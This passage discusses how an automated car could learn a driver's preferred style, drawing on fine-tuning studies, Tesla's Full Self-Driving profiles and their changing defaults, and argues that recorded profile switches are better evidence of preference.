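A carmaker could offer a few driving styles and let the customer choose, instead of inferring one, but Dong and colleagues' results seem to count against this. They fine-tuned three networks, one each on aggressive, normal and conservative driving. Hao, Jing and colleagues (2026) used the same categories in *StyleDrive*, labelling recorded drives with a mix of rules, a vision-language model and human checking. Even when each driver got the closest match within a category, the three networks' style scores were only 0.61 to 0.62, compared with 0.68 for personal fine-tuning. The network scored higher, at 0.665, before any fine-tuning, so something besides the coarseness of three categories probably lowered the scores.

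Tesla sells a driver-assistance system with named profiles. Tesla's *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, a chapter of the owner's manual, lists five:

| Profile | What the car does |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Drives under the speed limit |
| Chill | Uses slower lanes and rarely changes lane |
| Standard | Drives at normal speed and matches the flow of traffic |
| Hurry | Drives faster and changes lane more often |
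| Mad Max | Drives faster than Hurry and changes lane more often still |

The car saves the choice and links it to the driver. It sets its speed using the profile, speed limits, surrounding traffic and data from other Teslas.

Choosing a profile is easy, and it has an advantage over a demonstration because it concerns how the person wants the car to drive. Shah and colleagues describe earlier work in which people could adjust an automated car's settings. Participants often chose one of three presets (defensive, relaxed or sporty), and most settled on a stable set of values. Shah and colleagues recommend offering presets together with finer adjustments.

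Tesla has moved in the other direction. An earlier edition of *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)* let drivers set how far the car could exceed the speed limit separately from its profile. According to Tessie's *Version 2026.4.5*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, the scroll wheel that set this margin now changes the profile. Speed and lane changes therefore move together, much as speed and closeness do on the *STAGE* slider, so a driver can't choose to go fast and stay in one lane.

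The choice also depends on which options are offered and which is the default. The default used to be Standard and is now Sloth. Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026) suggests that a slow start lets new owners build confidence, and that it also helps while the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, is scrutinising the system. An owner who is still on Sloth after a month may like it or may never have opened the menu. The Australian menu that The Driven described in June 2026 had no Mad Max, so drivers there could not show a preference for it.

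A software update can change what a profile name means. After one update, a reviewer at Teslarati found that Hurry seemed to go no more than about 10 mph over the limit on highways, and that the steps between neighbouring profiles had become too large. A driver who then switched from Hurry to Mad Max may have wanted the same ride as before.

Tesla requires the person choosing a profile to watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment, which a passenger doesn't have to do. She may pick a slower profile because it is easier to supervise, and might choose a faster one in a car that needed no supervision.

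Changes of profile would be more informative than the profile itself, particularly if the carmaker recorded the road, the traffic and the software version each time. An owner who switches from Sloth to Standard on every motorway and back in every town has chosen each profile after experiencing the other. Those choices would be better evidence of how she wants to be driven than a network that reproduces her own driving perfectly.
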